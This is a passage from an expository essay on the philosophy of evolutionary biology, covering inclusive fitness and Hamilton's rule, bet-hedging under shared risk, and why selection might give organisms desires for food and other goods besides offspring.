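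Suppose a fraction *p* of the population carries a gene for helping. A helper's partner has the same gene by common descent with probability *r*, and is otherwise like an animal picked at random, so it also helps with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*. A non-helper's partner helps with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. If help is worth *b* offspring to the recipient and costs the helper *c*, then on average:

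- a helper leaves 4 − *c* + *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] offspring
- a non-helper leaves 4 + *b*(1 − *r*)*p* offspring.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *rb* − *c*, so helping spreads if *rb* is greater than *c*. This is Hamilton's rule. The fraction *p* has dropped out, so the rule doesn't depend on how common the gene is. Birch and Okasha (2015) recall that J. B. S. Haldane reportedly quipped, before the theory existed, that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Relatedness is 1/2 for brothers and 1/8 for cousins, so by Hamilton's rule he would break even in both cases.

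These sums count the offspring that each animal actually has, including those it owes to its partner's help. Biologists call this neighbour-modulated fitness. Hamilton preferred inclusive fitness, for which he "stripped" out the offspring that an individual owes to its social environment:

inclusive fitness = baseline + effect on own offspring + sum of (*r* × effect on each neighbour's offspring).

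A helper in the game has an inclusive fitness of 4 − *c* + *rb*, and a non-helper has 4. The difference is again *rb* − *c*, but here the animal's own behaviour produces all of it, so inclusive fitness also meets the condition of control.

Inclusive fitness is also easier to use in the field. Levin and Grafen consider groups in which only one randomly chosen animal gets a chance to help. A helper always leaves fewer offspring than it would have without helping, even when the gene for helping is spreading. The recipients gain offspring, and some of them carry the gene but never had a chance to help. A biologist who counted offspring would have to identify those recipients. To calculate inclusive fitness, the biologist only needs to see who helped whom, estimate how many offspring the helper lost and the recipient gained, and know how closely the animals are related.

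### Counting the same offspring twice

Hamilton excluded the effects of the social environment when counting an individual's offspring, and including them can reverse the answer about whether selection favours a gene. Suppose a gene leads its carriers to help their full siblings have three more offspring in total, but to have two fewer themselves. Relatedness is ½, so the gain is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and selection doesn't favour the gene.

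Now suppose a biologist starts with all of the carrier's own offspring. The carrier's siblings have the gene about half the time, so their help gives the carrier an average of 1.5 extra offspring. The carrier also loses 2 offspring by helping them. The biologist then adds the 1.5 credited to the carrier for that help. The total is 1.5 − 2 + 1.5 = 1, so the gene appears to be favoured. This is a mistake because it counts help twice, once for the animal that receives it and once for the animal that gives it. The entomologist E. O. Wilson had defined inclusive fitness in a way that invites this error, and Grafen criticised the definition in 1982.

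### What if the effects don't add up?

So far, help has been worth the same to everyone, but two hunters may catch more or less than twice as much as one. Suppose two siblings play the same game, and each gets an extra 0.4 offspring if both help. Inclusive fitness is supposed to assign to each animal the effects it causes, but neither sibling caused the extra 0.4 alone. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, agrees with the critics that Hamilton's definition, taken literally, makes sense only if effects add up and each depends on the actor's genes and not the recipient's.

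Treating organisms as maximisers can also give wrong predictions. Samir Okasha and Johannes Martens compared the behaviour that selection favours with the choices of a rational agent who cares about some quantity. Suppose an agent values its sibling's offspring at half the value of its own. If there is no bonus when both siblings help, the agent helps exactly when helping spreads under Hamilton's rule. Now suppose that a helper loses 2 offspring and its sibling gains 3, and that each gains a bonus of 0.4 if both help. When both help, each gains 3 − 2 + 0.4 = 1.4 offspring, which the agent values at 1.4 + 0.7 = 2.1. If the agent alone stops helping, it gains 3 and its sibling loses 2, which it values at 3 − 1 = 2, so it keeps helping.

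Selection does the opposite. In a population where nearly everyone helps, a helper gains 1.4. An animal with a rare gene for never helping has a sibling who helps only about half the time, because the sibling often has the same gene. The animal still gains 1.5 on average, so the gene spreads.

Levin and Grafen object that an agent who adds up everyone's offspring in this way isn't using Hamilton's inclusive fitness, since the sum double-counts. But they accept that it is unclear how to define inclusive fitness when effects aren't additive. Okasha and Martens found that a quantity from a 1979 paper by Grafen does match selection in this sort of game. The agent assumes that its sibling will copy its choice with probability *r*, which gives 1.5 for refusing and 1.4 for helping. Paternotte extended their result to every game with two players and two actions, but doubted that it would hold with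 three actions.

Laurent Lehmann and his co-authors also found that simple weighted sums fail in such games, and Levin and Grafen say that what both groups proposed was offspring number under other names. Offspring number predicts gene frequencies well, but it brings back the problem of control, because an animal can't choose its sibling's behaviour by choosing its own.

### Small steps

Birch and Levin and Grafen defend inclusive fitness as an approximation that works when genetic differences in behaviour are small. The sibling game shows why. Suppose the gene makes its carriers refuse to help on a fraction *δ* of occasions, independently of each other. In a population of helpers, a carrier's average number of offspring changes by

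−0.1*δ* + 0.2*δ*².

The squared term comes from occasions when both siblings refuse. If *δ* is 0.01, these are so rare that the total is negative, and the gene disappears. Weighing up the effects of one animal's change on itself and its sibling would lead us to expect this. If *δ* is greater than a half, the squared term is large enough to make the total positive, and the gene spreads. The approximation is therefore right about small changes but wrong about large ones, even though the rest of the game stays the same.

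Whether this is good enough depends on how evolution usually proceeds. Hamilton followed Fisher in thinking that complex adaptations come from many small changes. Fisher compared the process to focusing a microscope without knowing which way to turn the knob. A tiny turn has about an even chance of improving the focus, but a large one will probably overshoot. Birch notes two complications. Motoo Kimura pointed out that chance often eliminates mutations with small effects, and Allen Orr showed that the steps tend to be larger when a population is far from its optimum and smaller when it is close. The defence therefore seems strongest for traits that selection has nearly finished shaping, and Levin and Grafen think biologists mostly study such traits.

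When effects aren't additive, biologists can also redefine *b* and *c* as statistical associations between genes and reproductive success, which makes Hamilton's rule true in general. Birch compares this version of the rule to the statement that a candidate wins an American presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 votes in the electoral college. That statement is useful for organising explanations, but it doesn't predict who will win. The redefined rule also doesn't identify anything that individuals control. Much of the argument over inclusive fitness since 2010 has been about whether this version of the rule explains anything. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, recounts how a 2010 attack on the theory by Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson drew a reply with 137 signatories.

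Birch's conclusion is more limited than the as-if claim. He thinks inclusive fitness is the right standard for deciding whether a small change is an improvement, but this doesn't imply that organisms have reached the maximum or are close to it. The environment may change too fast, the necessary mutations may never occur, or chance may outweigh selection. Levin and Grafen themselves say that biologists use maximisation as a working hypothesis when they test ideas about social behaviour, and usually can't test whether organisms maximise inclusive fitness. Field studies can still show how accurate particular predictions are.

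### Folk inclusive fitness

Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, argue that biologists have been excluding too much from inclusive fitness. They propose that organisms maximise the total number of their own offspring plus their effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. They call this "folk inclusive fitness" because textbooks often define inclusive fitness this way by mistake.

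Their main example is a species that breeds in pairs. Only one member of a pair can have offspring, and it has two if the other helps and none otherwise. The first animal chooses a role and the second has to take the remaining one. If we exclude every offspring that depends on help, the breeder scores 0 and the helper scores 2*r*, so the first animal should choose to help, which is absurd. Folk inclusive fitness gives the breeder 2 and avoids the problem. Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues (2024) defended the same general approach in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution*, arguing that selection shapes organisms according to what individuals cause.

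Wild and West replied in a paper dated November 2026 that nobody who understands inclusive fitness excludes all help. They say the baseline should include the help that an average member of the population gets, and exclude only the unusual help that comes from having relatives with the same unusual genes. With this baseline, an animal that switches from breeding to helping loses two offspring and gains 2*r*, so breeding is better unless the two animals are clones. They also answer a similar claim that the theory would give a termite queen no inclusive fitness because she can't breed without workers.

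Fromhage and Jennions' reading has some basis in Hamilton's wording. He described the fitness an animal would have "if not exposed to any of the harms or benefits" of its social environment, which seems to exclude all social effects. But Levin and Grafen had already set out Wild and West's reading in 2019, specifying that the baseline leaves out only social behaviour that varies genetically. Birch's version also includes effects common to everyone in the baseline.

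Wild and West also object that folk inclusive fitness involves double counting. In the sibling example, it goes up by 1 for carriers of a gene that selection removes. Fromhage and Jennions had anticipated this objection. They compare the carrier's folk inclusive fitness with what it would have been if the carrier alone had not helped and its siblings had behaved as before. The carrier would still have received 1.5 from them, so the effect of its own helping is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is correct. Wild and West respond that this method adds an error and then subtracts it to reach the answer that ordinary inclusive fitness gives directly.

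They also say that an animal can't maximise folk inclusive fitness because it doesn't control the help it receives. This seems less convincing. If we hold the neighbours' behaviour fixed and fitness effects are additive, that help adds the same amount to each of the animal's options, so it doesn't change which is best. It does affect comparisons between animals, since helpers tend to have helpful relatives. Folk inclusive fitness can therefore rank one animal's options correctly, but it doesn't reliably show which animals' genes are spreading.

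Fromhage and Jennions claim a wider scope for their measure, including many cases where effects don't add up. They argue that a rarely expressed gene would spread if it changed an animal's behaviour so that the animal did better while its relatives behaved as before, so a population can be stable only if its members already maximise folk inclusive fitness. Wild and West doubt that rare expression makes double counting negligible, and think the new measure depends on weak selection as much as the old one does. Fromhage and Jennions accept that maximising isn't enough for stability. In the sibling game with the bonus, all the helpers maximise folk inclusive fitness, but a gene for never helping can still invade.

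### Do an organism's parts share a purpose?

All of this treats an organism as one agent with one objective. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha argues that this makes sense only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal. A cactus's water-storing stem and spines both help it survive, so it is reasonable to speak of the cactus's goal. If some of its traits worked against others, we might be able to assign goals to its parts but not to the whole plant.

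Genes in the same body usually benefit from the same things, because they mostly depend on the same offspring to reach the next generation. Some genes, called meiotic drivers, are exceptions because they get into more than the usual half of the sperm or eggs when an animal carries one copy. Suppose a male could father ten offspring. A gene he has one copy of would normally reach about five of them. If a driver gets into 90 per cent of his sperm but reduces his offspring to eight, it reaches an average of 7.2. Selection favours the driver, even though the male has fewer offspring and the other genes he has one copy of reach an average of only four.

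Selection will therefore also favour genes elsewhere in his body that suppress the driver. The biologist Egbert Leigh compared this to a "parliament of genes", in which the majority combine against a member that harms the rest. Fromhage and Jennions, like their critics, rely on a similar idea to explain why organisms look well designed as a whole. The suppressors may take a long time to prevail, though, and until they do, the male's body reflects conflicting selection on different genes.

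Sometimes there may be no clear majority among an organism's genes. The biologist David Haig has studied conflicts between the genes an animal inherits from its mother and those from its father. The *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* gives the example of a young animal taking food from its mother. Selection on the genes from its father favours demanding more than selection on the genes from its mother does, because the mother's later young may have different fathers, in which case they can share her genes but not his. Whatever amount the young animal demands, it can't be best for both sets of genes.

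The same difficulty arises above the level of the organism. Twyman and Gardner (2026) extend Grafen's analogy to insect colonies, treating the whole colony as the agent, and analyse separate cases where the queen's genes, the workers' genes, or both control what the colony does. The cases can differ because a queen and her workers aren't always equally related to the young they raise, so the colony's behaviour may spread the queen's genes more effectively than the workers'.

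## When outcomes are uncertain, does selection favour the highest expected number of offspring?

Biologists often compare strategies by their average number of offspring, as in the games between helpers and non-helpers. Selection often favours the strategy with the higher average, but that strategy can lose if the animals that use it tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

### Caution about food and caution about offspring

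Okasha distinguishes two reasons why selection may favour caution. He imagines an animal that can forage safely for 5 units of food, or take a risk and get either 9 units or 1, depending on whether it has to flee from a predator. The chances are equal, so both strategies bring in 5 units on average.

Animals can be cautious about food because each extra unit may add fewer offspring than the last. Suppose the number of offspring is the square root of the amount of food. The safe forager then has about 2.24 offspring on average, while the risky one has either 3 or 1, which averages 2. Selection favours the safe forager only because its expected number of offspring is higher. An animal can therefore be cautious about food while maximising its expected number of offspring.

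The relation between food and reproduction can also favour gambling. *The two faces of risk* (Autzen 2023) discusses a small bird that needs enough energy to survive a winter night. If it needs 6 units, it will die if it takes a guaranteed 5, but gambling on 9 or 1 gives it an even chance of surviving. However, most studies have failed to find the switch from caution to gambling that this model predicts.

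Okasha's other reason is that variation in offspring number can itself slow a strategy's growth, even if every unit of food produces one offspring, because populations grow by multiplication. If all the risky foragers get 9 units in one generation and 1 in the next, each founder has 9 × 1 = 9 descendants after two generations, while a safe forager has 5 × 5 = 25. Both strategies have an expected 5 offspring per generation, so the difference doesn't come from the expected number.

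### One draw or many

A strategy with less variable results can win even if it leaves fewer offspring on average. Suppose that in a large asexual population, offspring inherit their parent's strategy. Users of strategy A always leave 5 offspring. Users of strategy B all leave 12 in a good generation and 1 in a bad one, and each generation is equally likely to be good or bad. B's arithmetic mean is (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5. Its geometric mean is √(12 × 1), or about 3.46, which is the constant number of offspring that would produce the same growth over one good generation and one bad one. This is less than A's 5, so A will probably outgrow B over many generations.

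If each B has its own draw, the risk is independent. Predators may create this kind of risk by catching one animal and missing its neighbour. About half the Bs are lucky in any generation, so they average close to 6.5 offspring each. Starting from equal numbers, the Bs outnumber the As by nearly 14 to 1 after ten generations.

The risk is shared if one draw decides the fate of all the Bs, as a harsh winter might. Over ten generations with five good draws and five bad ones, each founding B has about 249,000 descendants (12⁵) and each founding A has about 9.8 million (5¹⁰), so the As now outnumber the Bs by 39 to 1.

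The expected number of Bs is still higher, at 6.5¹⁰ or about 135 million per founder, but this average depends heavily on a few very lucky runs. The Bs outnumber the As only if they get at least seven good draws in ten, which has a 17 per cent chance of happening. After a hundred generations, they need at least 65 good draws, and the chance of that is about 0.2 per cent. Over time, the gap between the expected number of Bs and the number of As keeps growing, while the chance that there are actually more Bs falls towards zero.

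Economists call these two kinds of risk idiosyncratic and aggregate, and biologists speak of demographic and environmental stochasticity. Okasha notes that most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. For example, perhaps three quarters of the Bs are lucky in a good year and only a quarter in a bad year. If good and bad years are equally common, each B has the same even chance of 12 or 1 in all of these cases:

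| How luck strikes the Bs | Average per B in a good year | Average per B in a bad year | Long-run growth per generation | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | B |
| Partly together | 9.25 | 3.75 | 5.89 | B |
| All together | 12 | 1 | 3.46 | A |

A wins only if the Bs largely share the same luck. In this example, more than about 88 per cent of them have to be lucky in good years, and the same percentage unlucky in bad ones.

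The mathematical biologist John McNamara and the economist Arthur Robson worked out a rule that covers the whole range. For each state of the environment *s*, with probability *p*(*s*), we take the average number of offspring *r*(*s*) that users of a strategy leave. In a large population, selection favours the strategy with the highest value of

Σ *p*(*s*) log *r*(*s*).

Luck that affects individuals independently averages out within *r*(*s*), so it doesn't put a type at a disadvantage. Luck that varies from year to year does, because maximising the average logarithm is the same as maximising the geometric mean, which variation lowers when the arithmetic mean stays the same.

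The geneticist John Gillespie offered simpler approximations in 1977. With independent risk, a strategy's fitness is roughly its mean number of offspring minus the variance divided by the population size, so variation matters little except in small populations. With shared risk, fitness is roughly the mean minus half the variance. This second approximation works well for small fluctuations around one offspring each. A strategy that leaves 1.1 or 0.9 offspring with equal probability scores 0.995, almost exactly its geometric mean. But B would score minus 8.6, so the logarithms are safer for large fluctuations.

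### Hedging

A beats B under shared risk, but a mixture of the two does better than either. Suppose a gene makes each of its carriers play B with probability *x*, independently of the others. Its carriers average 5 + 7*x* offspring in good years and 5 − 4*x* in bad ones. The geometric mean of these is largest when *x* is 15/56, or about 27 per cent. The carriers then average 6.88 offspring in good years and 3.93 in bad ones, giving a geometric mean of about 5.20, compared with 5 for pure A.

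Biologists call this bet-hedging, although some use the term more broadly for any strategy that accepts a lower average number of offspring to reduce variation. Hedging is essential if every available option sometimes fails completely. Under shared risk, a strategy that leaves either 12 offspring or none has a geometric mean of zero, and the first bad year eliminates it. If two such strategies fail in different years, a gene that leads some carriers to follow one and some the other can survive both kinds of year.

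### Is the result a form of irrationality?

In 1996 Robson used shared risk to argue that selection can favour choices that seem irrational. In one of his examples, which Okasha retells, individuals choose between two gambles. In the first, either everyone who takes it leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1, with equal chance. The second gives an equal chance of 8.5 or 1, drawn separately for each individual. Anyone who only wants more offspring of their own should choose the first, since it is better if they are lucky and no worse if they aren't. But the first gamble has a geometric mean of 3, while the second gives a large population a steady average of 4.75, so selection favours individuals who choose the second.

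No utility function based on an individual's own offspring can reproduce that choice, as long as more offspring always means more utility. If all risk is independent, utility can be the number of offspring, and if all risk is shared, it can be the logarithm of that number. But when an individual faces both kinds of risk, its own odds aren't enough to predict what selection favours.

Okasha concludes that evolution has a closer connection with non-expected utility theories than with expected utility theory. Economists developed these theories partly because people often violate the independence axiom. In many of them, an agent maximises a weighted average of utilities, but the weights can differ from the true probabilities. McNamara had shown that selection under shared risk can be described in the same form. The favoured strategy maximises

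Σ *p*\*(*s*) *r*(*s*),

where the weight *p*\*(*s*) is proportional to *p*(*s*) divided by the population's average number of offspring in state *s*. States in which the population does badly therefore get extra weight. In a population that plays B 27 per cent of the time, the good year gets a weight of 4/11 and the bad year 7/11, though each has a probability of one half. With these weights, A and B are both worth exactly 5.

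Okasha also compares this with Maurice Allais's complaint about expected utility theory. Allais thought that a person might turn down a gamble either because extra money is worth less and less to them or because they dislike variation in how well off they end up, and that orthodox theorists couldn't tell these two reasons apart. In biology the difference is clear, since diminishing returns to food and variation in offspring number affect selection separately.

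The parallel is mainly in the mathematics. In the economic theories, the weights reflect something about the agent, such as a dread of bad outcomes, whereas McNamara's weights depend on how the rest of the population is doing. If everyone else plays A, the population average is 5 in every year and the weights equal the true probabilities. The same gamble can therefore have different weights in different populations, even for identical individuals. Okasha says it is still an open question whether evolution explains the particular violations that behavioural economists have found in people.

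### Grafen's reply

Grafen, in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), argued that individuals still maximise an ordinary expectation in these cases, as long as we count their offspring relative to everyone else's. If population size stays constant, one offspring in a population of ten is a tenth of the next generation, but a thousand offspring in a population of a million are only a thousandth. Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average that year, and expected relative fitness is the mean of this over the possible years.

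In *Absolute Fitness, Relative Fitness, and Utility*, Orr (2007) considers the puzzle of where anything like an investor's understandable dislike of variation enters the mathematics of selection. Counting relative numbers gives one answer, because an extra offspring adds less to a strategy's share of the population in a year when everyone has many. The extra offspring in a good year therefore don't fully make up for those lost in a bad one.

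But suppose we take the reply to mean that whichever strategy has the higher expected relative fitness will take over. Consider a few Bs in a population of As, with fully shared risk. The average is 5 in both kinds of year, so a B's expected relative fitness is

½ × 12/5 + ½ × 1/5 = 1.3.

The As score 1, so by this measure B should spread, but it eventually disappears. The ratio of Bs to As is multiplied by 2.4 in a good year and by 0.2 in a bad one. A good year and a bad year together multiply it by 0.48, so the Bs' share of the population shrinks in the long run.

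The Bs' expected share does rise at first. If they are 1 per cent of the population, they will be about 2.4 per cent after a good year and 0.2 per cent after a bad one, which averages nearly 1.3 per cent. As with their expected number, though, a few lucky runs raise the average, and their share will probably decline. The criterion also favours whichever strategy is rare, so it doesn't consistently rank A above B. A few As in a population of Bs would have an expected relative fitness of 2.7.

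Grafen's *Developments of the Price equation and natural selection under uncertainty* (2000) works through a similar case. One type leaves one offspring in normal years but none in occasional bad years, while its rival leaves a constant number *k* every year. If bad years have a probability of 0.1 and *k* is 0.8, the first type's expected share initially rises, because it leaves 0.9 offspring on average and its rival leaves 0.8. But a bad year is certain to come eventually, and the type will then die out. Grafen's equations give the correct expected share throughout if relative fitness is recalculated as the population changes. The expected share later falls, partly because the type is more likely to have gone extinct, and partly because its own success raises the population average to which its fitness is compared.

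Grafen's claim about maximising is narrower than the one that fails here, because it concerns equilibrium. He shows that a strategy is optimal if and only if no alternative has an expected relative fitness above 1 in a population that plays it. Pure A fails this test because B has an expected relative fitness of 1.3 in a population of As. Pure A is indeed not optimal, since a gene that made its carriers play B only 1 per cent of the time would have a geometric mean of about 5.015 and so would spread among the As. In a population that plays the optimal mixture, A, B and every combination of them score exactly 1, so no alternative does better.

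The test therefore correctly shows that a little of B would help, but it doesn't show that a gene for always playing B would succeed. Inclusive fitness likewise gives the right answer for small changes in behaviour but can fail for large ones. The test also depends on mixed strategies being available. Following McNamara, Grafen assumes that if mutations can produce two phenotypes, another mutation can produce any random mixture of them. He calls this assumption untrue, though often reasonable. If mutations could produce only pure A and pure B, A would take over, but individuals playing A would not be maximising expected relative fitness, because any one of them would have done better by playing B.

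Where the assumption holds, selection again favours maximising an expectation, with undistorted probabilities. The economist Philip Curry used the same idea to answer Robson. An individual whose utility is its relative number of offspring can make the choices selection favours and still maximise expected utility. Okasha explains that Robson and Curry don't contradict each other, because they describe the outcomes differently. Robson treats having five offspring as the same outcome in every year, while Curry treats it as a better outcome in a year when others have few.

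Curry's redefinition of the outcomes is less suspicious than most, because it comes from the genetics and not from a wish to rescue the theory. But it changes what "expected fitness" means. If the term means an individual's own expected number of offspring, the claim that selection makes organisms maximise expected fitness is false when risks are shared. Okasha also doubts that most organisms could track their relative success. They wouldn't need to if they inherited a suitable mixture of behaviours, but the best mixture depends on which risks they face.

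### Who is hedging?

Grafen thinks the idea of bet-hedging is misleading when applied to an individual's decisions. In one of his examples, wet and dry years are equally likely, and a mother divides her effort between offspring that survive only in wet years and offspring that survive only in dry ones. If every mother splits her effort evenly, half of it goes to offspring that survive, whatever the weather. If each mother instead tosses her own coin and puts all her effort into one kind, either all her offspring survive or none do, but across a large population, half the effort still goes to offspring that survive each year. Selection favours neither strategy over the other, although individual results vary far more under the second.

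Selection depends on how much the total number of offspring produced by all carriers of a gene varies from year to year. Grafen accepts that successful genes maximise the geometric mean of this total, but he objects that the carriers of a gene don't make decisions as a group, and that biologists don't normally look for design at that level.

Some biologists have described hedging as "coin-flipping altruism", because a gene seems to cause some of its carriers to take a worse option for the benefit of the rest. In the optimal mixture of A and B, the carriers who play A have 5 offspring, and those who play B have 6.5 on average. But the two groups do equally well relative to the population as a whole, because A's offspring make up a larger share of the next generation in bad years, when the population produces few others.

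### Bold and cautious individuals

A population could also hedge if its members consistently differed in how much risk they accept. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, model a population whose members all choose between a certain number of offspring and a gamble with shared risk. If the safe option gives 1 offspring and the gamble gives 4 or ¼, the long-run growth factor is 1 whether everyone chooses the safe option or everyone gambles. If half choose each option, the average is 2.5 offspring in good years and 0.625 in bad ones, and the growth factor rises to 1.25.

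They calculate how attitudes to risk should vary within a population for it to grow as fast as possible over many different choices. The boldest individuals should value a gamble at its arithmetic mean, and the most cautious at its harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. B has an arithmetic mean of 6.5 offspring and a harmonic mean of about 1.85. Everyone should therefore choose B if the safe option offers less than 1.85 offspring, and nobody should if it offers more than 6.5. If it offers 5, 27 per cent should choose B, as in the optimal mixture.

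In an earlier draft under the same title, Heller and Nehama (2021) simulated 10.7 million choices with randomly generated odds and payoffs. A population in which everyone maximised the expected number of offspring lost 7.7 per cent of the best possible growth rate, and one in which everyone maximised the average logarithm of offspring number lost 2.1 per cent. A population with attitudes spread evenly between these two extremes lost only about 0.15 per cent.

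This makes it plausible that selection could favour variety in attitudes to risk, but it is not strong evidence that human variety arose this way. Heller and Nehama cite life insurance data suggesting that about 80 per cent of people fall within their predicted range, but those data concern risks to money, not to the number of offspring, as in the model. The variety also has to reappear in each generation. If bold parents had only bold offspring and cautious parents only cautious ones, the two lineages would compete much as A and B do. A single gene would have to produce both kinds of individual, or make each individual bold at some times and cautious at others, a possibility Heller and Nehama also consider.

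### Pessimism

Selection might also make animals pessimistic about good outcomes. An animal that compares options by their expected number of offspring, and can't judge which risks it shares with others, will choose B over A because 6.5 is more than 5. It would choose A if it gave B's good outcome a weight below 4/11, and with a weight of about 0.22 it would value B at its geometric mean. The correction can only reduce the weight on good outcomes, because a geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean. In rank-dependent utility theory, which the economist John Quiggin and others developed in the 1980s, giving good outcomes less weight than their probability is called pessimism.

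Herders in arid northern Kenya seem to show why pessimism could be an advantage. Goat herds grow about three times as fast as camel herds, even allowing for the many goats that die in droughts. But herders in the region favour mixed herds, and add many more camels once they are wealthy enough. By one estimate, a household with a mixed herd of mostly camels has a nearly 70 per cent chance of long-term survival, compared with 0.4 per cent for a household that keeps only goats. A drought hits all the goats at once, and a household that has lost its whole herd can't benefit from the good years that follow.

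The herders may know how often droughts come and care more about keeping their household going than about owning as many animals as possible. That would be consistent with ordinary expected utility theory, so their choice doesn't show that they distort probabilities. An animal could likewise choose A over B by valuing offspring on a logarithmic scale while using the true odds. The case for pessimism depends on the assumption that selection couldn't build the correction into the animal's values and had to build it into the probability weights instead.

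A fixed pessimism would also be a disadvantage where risks are independent. An animal that valued B at 3.46 would choose A even if the outcome of each B were drawn separately, and the descendants of animals that chose B would soon outnumber its own. Experiments usually find, however, that people tend to give extra weight to unlikely extremes, including very good ones, so they can be optimistic about a lottery ticket and pessimistic about more likely gains.

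## Why would selection give organisms desires for anything other than fitness?

Most animals seem to value food, safety and sex, and people also value status and much else. Economists find this puzzling. If descendants are all that count in evolution, an animal could want only descendants and treat food as a means to that end, much as people treat money as a means to what it buys. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people "have utility for anything else". Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point out that people even forgo having children for the sake of other goods. During the demographic transition, incomes rose but families became smaller.

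### Owners and managers

The usual answer borrows the principal-agent problem from economics. The owner of a firm (the principal) hires a manager (the agent), who knows far more about its daily business. The owner sees only the profits, which also depend on luck, and so writes a contract that gives the manager a reason to raise them. In 1994 the economist Ken Binmore proposed treating evolution as the principal and the individual organism as the agent. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) uses this comparison to explain why organisms have desires at all.

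No one designs an animal's desires the way an owner writes a manager's contract. Animals whose desires happened to lead to more offspring passed those desires on, and after enough generations the surviving desires look well chosen. Rayo and Robson note that the comparison is also inexact because selection can change what animals enjoy but can't easily give them facts, whereas an owner can tell the manager things but can't change what the manager enjoys.

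The model depends on a difference between two kinds of information. Some facts about what leads to offspring hold for thousands of generations, such as that fatty food is rich in energy. An animal can inherit a liking for fat because ancestors who liked it left more offspring. Other facts, such as where the prey is this morning and how strong it looks, are local and change too quickly for selection to have shaped a response to each case, but the animal can see them itself.

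Rayo and Robson consider other ways of combining the two. An animal born knowing everything that mattered to its ancestors could want only offspring and still choose well. But people aren't born knowing, for example, that the compatibility of a mate's immune system with their own matters to their children. They apparently just like how a compatible mate smells. At the other extreme, an animal could be an automaton with a fixed response to every possible situation, but the list of responses would be immense.

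That leaves an animal that inherits desires and works out for itself how to satisfy them. Under certain assumptions, Rayo and Robson prove that the simplest utility function that always leads such an animal to the best choice has the form

utility = offspring + a term for the action itself.

The second term depends only on the action and the long-standing facts. In the case of eating, it would be a liking for food.

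### Too few offspring to learn from

An animal might manage without inherited desires if it could find out from its own experience what leads to offspring. Robson and Robalino give an example of why this works badly. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, so its expected number is 5/3. Option B has the odds reversed, and its expected number is 4/3. An animal that knows none of this tries each option once and sticks with whichever gave more offspring, choosing at random if they tie. A wins the trial with probability 4/9 and ties with probability 4/9, so the animal settles on A only

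4/9 + ½ × 4/9 = 2/3

of the time. From then on it averages about 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for an animal born preferring A. If every generation had to choose afresh, the second type would have about twice as many descendants after ten generations. More practice helps surprisingly slowly. An animal that tried each option nine times would have about 27 offspring in the process, and would still settle on the wrong option about 7.5 per cent of the time.

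Food gives much faster feedback than offspring do, because a forager can compare two berry patches every day but may have only a few chances in its life to compare numbers of young. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson 2001) analyses a problem of this kind, in which an individual chooses repeatedly between gambles with unknown odds, like a row of slot machines. An individual whose utility function reflects how outcomes contribute to expected offspring can adapt quickly to whatever the odds turn out to be. It doesn't need beliefs about probabilities, because a simple rule of thumb is enough. Robson also found that any rule that does best under all possible odds must have this utility function implicit in its choices, so the individual may only be choosing as if it had the function.

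### The animal that likes food

Samuelson and Swinkels model a single decision. An animal can take a meal or leave it, and it succeeds if it survives long enough to breed. Let Δ be the amount by which eating really changes its chance of success, and δ the animal's own estimate of that amount. The best rule is to eat when Δ > 0, but the animal can only go by its estimate. If success is worth 1 to the animal and the act of eating is worth *y*, it eats when

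*y* + δ > 0.

For an animal that wants only to breed, *y* is 0.

Suppose the animal can see how dangerous a meal is but doesn't realise that stored fat will help it through a famine, so it always underestimates the benefit of eating by 0.2. If it goes without, it has a 0.6 chance of surviving to breed. It meets three kinds of meal equally often:

| Meal | Chance of breeding if it eats | Real change (Δ) | Its estimate (δ) |
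|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Slightly risky | 0.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Dangerous | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

An animal that wants only to breed takes the safe meal and refuses the others, so its average chance of breeding is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.7. One that also likes food, with a *y* of 0.3, takes the slightly risky meal as well, raising its average to about 0.73. If every survivor has three young, the first animal averages 2.1 young and the second 2.2. Liking food too much is worse than not liking it at all, because an animal with a *y* of 0.5 would also take the dangerous meal and average only 2.0.

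The food-lover takes the slightly risky meal even though it estimates that doing so lowers its chance of breeding. It still leaves more offspring than the animal that is trying to breed, although an observer who knew its estimate might conclude that it was sacrificing offspring for the pleasure of eating.

Suppose both animals now learn about famine, so that their estimates become correct. The animal that wants only to breed chooses perfectly. The food-lover takes the dangerous meal, because 0.3 − 0.2 is more than 0, and its expected number of young falls from 2.2 to 2.0. Its liking for food used to make up for ignoring famine, but now makes it overvalue food.

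Samuelson and Swinkels show that an agent that fully understands the world does strictly better if it wants only descendants. If it doesn't fully understand the world, the best strength for a desire depends on what it fails to understand. For example, people who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need a separate desire for courtship, however important courtship is to reproduction.

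The agent's errors may also vary from one kind of decision to another. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine people who judge the danger of a hunt fairly well but the risk of famine badly. A strong liking for meat would send them hunting on dangerous days, and a weak one would let them pass up meat already in front of them. Selection could solve this by making them feel worse when food is within reach and they don't eat it. They would then eat what was there without becoming more eager to hunt. This might be why people who happily leave cashews in a cupboard find it hard to ignore a bowl of them on the table. If so, the temptation helped our ancestors and isn't only a result of food having become plentiful.

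### Is a fitness goal impossible?

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides made the stronger claim that goals such as "have as many offspring as possible" are "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system".

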